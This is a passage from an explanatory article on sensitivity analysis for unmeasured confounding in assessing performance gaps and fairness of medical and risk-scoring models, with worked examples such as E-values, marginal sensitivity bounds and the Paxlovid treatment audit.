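- *R*<sub>2</sub> is how many times as often the model misses disease at the hardest level as at the easiest. It misses 40% of mild cases and 5% of severe ones, so *R*<sub>2</sub> is 8.

The factor can multiply the ratio of miss rates by at most

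*R*<sub>1</sub> × *R*<sub>2</sub> / (*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> − 1).

For severity, the limit is 24/10 = 2.4, which is enough to explain the observed ratio of 2.17. Severity would reach this limit if all of Group 2's cases and a third of Group 1's were mild. A weaker factor, with both ratios equal to 2, could explain a ratio of at most 1.33, so Group 2's miss rate would still be at least 1.6 times Group 1's among comparable patients.

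Researchers who have no estimate of either ratio can ask how large both would have to be if they were equal. Setting *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> to the same value and solving for it gives the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the observed ratio. For a ratio of 2.17, the E-value is about 3.76. At least one of the factor's two ratios must be this large to explain the whole gap. If one is smaller, the other has to be larger to compensate. With *R*<sub>1</sub> at 3, *R*<sub>2</sub> must be at least 5.2, and severity exceeds this easily.

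Severity explains the entire gap in this illustration, even though an E-value of 3.76 might look reassuringly high. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, give no cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the outcome and on the factors researchers have already adjusted for.

The result also depends on how researchers express the gap. The same 14-point gap gives an E-value of 3.76 when they compare missed cases but only 1.66 when they compare detected ones, because 88% is 1.19 times 74%. If a study reports odds ratios instead, the formula applies directly only when the outcome is rare. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first when the outcome affects 15% of people or more.

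With 100 ill patients in each group, the ratio of 2.17 has a 95% uncertainty range of about 1.16 to 4.05. The E-value for the lower end is only 1.6, so chance and a fairly weak hidden factor could together account for the gap. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend always reporting this lower-end E-value as well.

### Limits on who gets tested or treated

A hidden factor can also influence whose disease enters the records, as when doctors test some ill patients but not others. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, puts a limit on this influence. Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that a patient with recorded features *x* gets a test, and *e*(*x*, *u*) the chance given the hidden factor *u* as well. The odds are the chance of a test divided by the chance of no test. The model assumes that

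1/Λ ≤ odds of *e*(*x*, *u*) / odds of *e*(*x*) ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, the hidden factor doesn't affect a patient's chance of being tested once the recorded features are accounted for. If Λ is 2, a patient with a 50% chance of being tested based on the recorded features could have a true chance between 33% and 67%.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Doctors test 50 of them and find that 20, or 40%, are ill. Zhao and colleagues explain that it is enough to let *u* be the outcome itself, here whether the patient is ill. With Λ at 2, illness and health must each be at least half and at most twice as common among untested patients as among tested ones. At least 20% of the untested patients are therefore ill and at least 30% are healthy, so between 10 and 35 of them are ill. This puts the total number of ill patients among the 100 between 30 and 55. Without the limit set by Λ, it could be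 from 20 to 70.

### Using measured variables to choose a limit

*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes choosing a plausible limit as the main difficulty of sensitivity analysis. Few people can judge whether 1.5 or 3 is a realistic value of Λ. But a doctor may be able to say whether an unrecorded factor is likely to matter more than age, and researchers can measure how much age matters.

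One common method is to remove a recorded variable, repeat the analysis and see how much the result changes. Suppose a performance gap is 14 points after adjusting for age and several other variables, and 17 points when age is left out. Adjusting for age changes the gap by 3 points, so a hidden factor would have to change it by about 4.7 times as much as age does to explain the remaining 14.

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build this comparison into the analysis by assuming that

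hidden confounding ≤ Γ × measured confounding.

They point out that researchers often ignore the uncertainty in the measured part. In the illustration, the effect of age could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points. If it is 1 point, the hidden factor would have to matter 14 times as much as age; if it is 5 points, only 2.8 times as much. Allowing for this uncertainty can make a conclusion look either more or less secure.

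Removing one variable at a time can also mislead. If the records contain both tumour size and tumour stage, removing either may change little because the other carries much of the same information. McClean and colleagues suggest removing related variables together. They also warn that researchers could choose weak variables for the comparison to make their results seem robust.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that even a careful comparison cannot rule out a hidden confounder and can only help people judge whether one of a given size is plausible. For example, a gene variant could affect a blood test more than any variable in the patient's records does.

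### Data from before a treatment existed

Older data can sometimes replace part of the guesswork. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) asked whether patients who would die without a treatment were equally likely to receive it in every racial group. This cannot be measured directly, because nobody can know whether a treated patient would have died without the treatment.

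Before the treatment became available, no patient received it. Researchers can use records from that period to estimate the risk of death without treatment for patients with given features, then apply the estimates to later patients. This avoids the usual problem that doctors choose whom to treat using information missing from the records. The method assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk without treatment in both periods, and that the features of those who would die are distributed in the same way within each group.

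The estimated risk alone can narrow the range of possible treatment rates. In an example from the paper, 90 of 100 patients would die if untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 treatments can have gone to patients who would have survived anyway, so at least 40 went to patients who would have died. The treatment rate among the latter is therefore between 44% (40/90) and 56% (50/90), whatever hidden information the doctors used.

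The calculation often rules nothing out for a whole population. If 30 of 100 patients would die and doctors treat 30, those 30 could include all of the patients who would die or none of them. Dividing patients by a recorded feature, such as age, can narrow the range. Suppose 27 of the 30 deaths would occur among 30 older patients, and doctors treat 27 of those older patients and 3 of the 70 younger ones. Only 3 older patients go untreated, so doctors must treat at least 24 of the 27 who would die. Across the whole population, they therefore treat at least 24 of the 30 patients who would die, or 80%.

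Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using a US database of more than 7 million confirmed cases from 76 data-sharing centres. They limited the analysis to eligible outpatients. Without any assumption about hidden confounding, the bounds were useless, because doctors treated more patients than the few who would have died without treatment.

The team therefore added a limit, γ, similar to the one in the marginal sensitivity model but using probabilities instead of odds:

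1/γ ≤ P(treated | would survive untreated, *x*) / P(treated | would die untreated, *x*) ≤ γ.

High-risk Black patients were less likely to receive Paxlovid than high-risk White patients for every γ up to 1.11, and less likely than high-risk Asian patients for every γ up to 1.21. To judge these limits, the researchers calculated how much diabetes, a known risk factor for severe COVID-19, changed a patient's chance of treatment. The largest ratio was 1.09. They concluded that a hidden confounder would have to influence treatment more than diabetes did to explain either difference.

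For Black and White patients, the difference between 1.11 and 1.09 is small. Doctors are supposed to give priority to high-risk patients, so an unrecorded sign of frailty could plausibly influence their decisions more than diabetes does. The assumption of stable risk is also hard to meet for COVID-19, since new variants and vaccination changed how dangerous the disease was.

The limits describe a worst case in which the hidden factor works in opposite directions in the two groups. To close the gap at 1.11, doctors would have to be more likely to treat Black patients who would die untreated than similar Black patients who would survive untreated, and do the reverse for White patients. A hidden sign of frailty that made doctors equally more likely to treat frail patients in both groups would not close the gap as easily.

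The team also tested the method on partly simulated data, where they knew the true treatment rates and had set γ to 1.5, and the bounds contained the true rates. The study examined doctors' decisions rather than a diagnostic model, but its approach could help assess any system that allocates a new treatment.

### Bounds on a model's error rates

When doctors test only some patients, the true positive rate becomes uncertain. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how to calculate the possible ranges of this rate, the false positive rate, the average error and the differences between groups. An early version, *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*, focused on the risk scores that judges and lenders use.

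The researchers assume a limit on how much the risk of disease can differ between tested and untested patients with the same records, rather than on how a hidden factor affects testing. They consider this difference in risk easier to judge than the reasons behind past decisions. They also show that the marginal sensitivity model implies such a limit.

The following table uses invented numbers for illustration. It assumes that untested patients are between half and twice as likely to be ill as tested patients with the same records.

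| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients (of whom ill) | 80 (32) | 20 (1) |
| Untested patients | 20 | 80 |
| Ill patients among the untested, if equally likely to be ill | 8 | 4 |
| Ill patients among the untested, within the limit | 4 to 16 | 2 to 8 |

Among tested patients, the true positive rate is 32/33 = 97%. If the untested patients are equally likely to be ill, the rate among all patients is 40/45 = 89%. The lowest possible rate is 36/45 = 80%, when as few flagged patients and as many unflagged patients as possible are ill. The highest, in the opposite case, is 48/51 = 94%. If the model detects 85% of disease in another group where everyone is tested, researchers cannot tell which group it works better for, because 85% lies between these limits.

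Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 loan applications at an Australian bank. The bank could observe defaults only for the third of applications that led to a loan. A credit score seemed less accurate for people with lower incomes, with an average squared error of 0.169, compared with 0.136 for people with higher incomes. This difference could disappear only if the analysis allowed for the possibility that applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with one.

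The score's AUC was nearly equal in the two income groups, at 0.616 and 0.603. When the researchers allowed a ratio of up to 1.25, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.581 to 0.654 in the first group and from 0.567 to 0.653 in the second, so they could not tell which group had the higher AUC. A conclusion about one measure of performance can therefore be much more secure than a conclusion about another.

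*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) also found large differences between measures when it tested the effects of faulty labels and selective data. The most robust measure compared the share of people flagged in each group, which does not depend on the true labels. The most fragile compared the share of flagged people who really have the outcome. The robust measure is often less useful for a diagnostic model, because groups with different rates of disease should not necessarily be flagged at equal rates.

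### Training a model against the worst case

Researchers can use bounds to train a model as well as to test one. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, divide the difference between groups in an outcome into three parts:

- The direct effect is the part that comes from group membership itself.
- The indirect effect passes through mediators, such as late diagnosis.
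- The spurious effect comes from other variables associated with the group, such as age.

Measuring these effects requires hypothetical comparisons. For example, researchers might need to know what the outcome would be for patients in Group 1 if they belonged to Group 2 but kept their current severity. A hidden confounder makes the answer uncertain. The team rewrites each comparison as a combination of quantities that can be estimated from the data and simpler ones that cannot. It then finds the highest and lowest values of the unknown quantities under a generalised version of the marginal sensitivity model. The resulting bounds are as narrow as possible under that model.

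During training, the program adjusts the model to make accurate predictions while keeping the worst possible value of each effect below a threshold chosen by the developer. The researchers tested this on simulated data with a known hidden confounder, comparing it with ordinary training and with training that ignored hidden confounding:

| Training method | Bounds on the direct effect | Bounds on the indirect effect |
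|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The figures are averages over five runs. The team also trained models to predict the prison sentences of drug offenders from a US survey. The ordinary model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the new one predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effect of hidden confounding in these data, so the experiment shows how the method behaves but does not test whether its bounds are right.

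Unlike sentencing, diagnosis has a correct answer for each patient. If late referral has made disease more advanced in one group, forcing the indirect effect to zero could make the model underestimate how ill those patients are. In medicine, the bounds may therefore be more useful for finding the source of a difference than as a training target. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) uses them this way, to estimate how much changing a mediator would reduce a health disparity. In its application, the estimated reduction was small, and hidden confounding could easily have accounted for it.

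Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) presents a method from 2019 that calculates how far hidden confounding could change such a prediction, but only for a restricted class of causal models. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a Bayesian method for bounding measures of counterfactual fairness and tests it on COMPAS, a dataset of scores predicting whether offenders will commit another crime.

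### Medical images

Most of these methods were developed for tables of recorded features, and their use on medical images is still early. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) presents a method for generating images under different assumptions about a hidden confounder. In one experiment on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the researchers hid each patient's age and the direction of the X-ray. The generated images resembled unconfounded X-rays more closely than those from two other methods did. However, the measure of resemblance does not show whether individual clinical features are accurate, and the experiment did not calculate how much age or X-ray direction contributed to a performance gap.

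Another approach is to search for hidden groups of patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports larger performance gaps between subgroups found by an algorithm than between subgroups defined by recorded information. The true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered subgroups. In one subgroup, a model for detecting an enlarged heart flagged 98% of people with the condition and 98% of people without it. Differences in how common the disease was could not explain all the gaps.

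Developers can also calculate a worst case without finding the subgroup. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates how badly a model could perform on any subgroup above a chosen size. In the severity illustration, the model misses 12 of every 100 ill patients in Group 1. At worst, all 12 would belong to a hidden subgroup of 20 patients, and the model would detect 8 of those 20, or 40%. The true rate for the 20 mild cases is 60%. Developers must assume a size for the subgroup, but they don't need to know what its members have in common.

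### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

The bounds are sometimes too wide to guide decisions, as in the first Paxlovid analysis, and this is a common objection to them. But a wide range can still be enough for a particular decision. Suppose a hospital considers any gap above 5 points between equally ill patients unacceptable. If the possible range is 7 to 21 points, the hospital should ask the developer to improve the model, even though it does not know the exact gap. If the range is −2 to 14 points, measuring severity in a random sample of patients is a better next step than retraining.

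Better methods can narrow the range without stronger assumptions. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) describes bounds that can be tighter than Ding and VanderWeele's and require the analyst to choose one fewer quantity. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes neural networks trained in advance to calculate bounds for several types of sensitivity model, which could make it easier to compare their results. But if the data contain little information about the hidden factor, only an assumption can make the range narrow.

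Chance variation between doctors can sometimes provide that information. Suppose a hospital assigns similar patients to doctors at random. One doctor tests 90% of her patients and finds disease in 18% of all her patients. Since only 10% went untested, between 18% and 28% of her patients must be ill. The same range applies to a colleague who tests far fewer people, because the two doctors have similar patients. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such differences to set limits on how much hidden confounding there could be. They can also use a later health outcome in place of the missing test result, if that outcome is equally informative for tested and untested patients.

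### Whether the limit is just a judgement

Another objection is that researchers can get the answer they want by choosing a convenient limit on hidden confounding. But an analysis that leaves out the sensitivity analysis also sets a limit, because it assumes that hidden confounding is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues give beta carotene as an example of how misleading that assumption can be. By 1990, observational studies seemed to support the idea that beta carotene and related nutrients in food protected against lung cancer. Four years later, a randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among those who did not.

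Researchers can also avoid choosing a single limit by reporting the point at which their conclusion would change, such as the ratio of 1.69 in the bank study, and letting readers judge whether that value is plausible. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calculates bounds on a treatment's effect without such a limit, using only how likely people with given features were to receive the treatment. These bounds have to allow for any strength of hidden confounding, so they may be wider than those based on a well-supported limit.

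Selective reporting is harder to prevent. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a survey of 87 articles that used E-values. Only 34 named a specific variable that might have confounded the results, and 33 reported the E-value for the main estimate but not for the end of its uncertainty range. The E-values also seemed larger than those other researchers had calculated for whole fields, which suggests some authors left out unfavourable ones. Of 69 comparison articles without E-values, 52 did not discuss hidden confounding.

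VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that journals require some form of sensitivity analysis, so that researchers cannot report it only when it supports their conclusion. Developers of a medical AI model could also state before testing which hidden factors they consider plausible and which measured variables they will compare those factors with. People may still disagree about whether severity could differ by 20 or 40 points, but they can check either figure against cancer registries, earlier studies or a random sample of patients.
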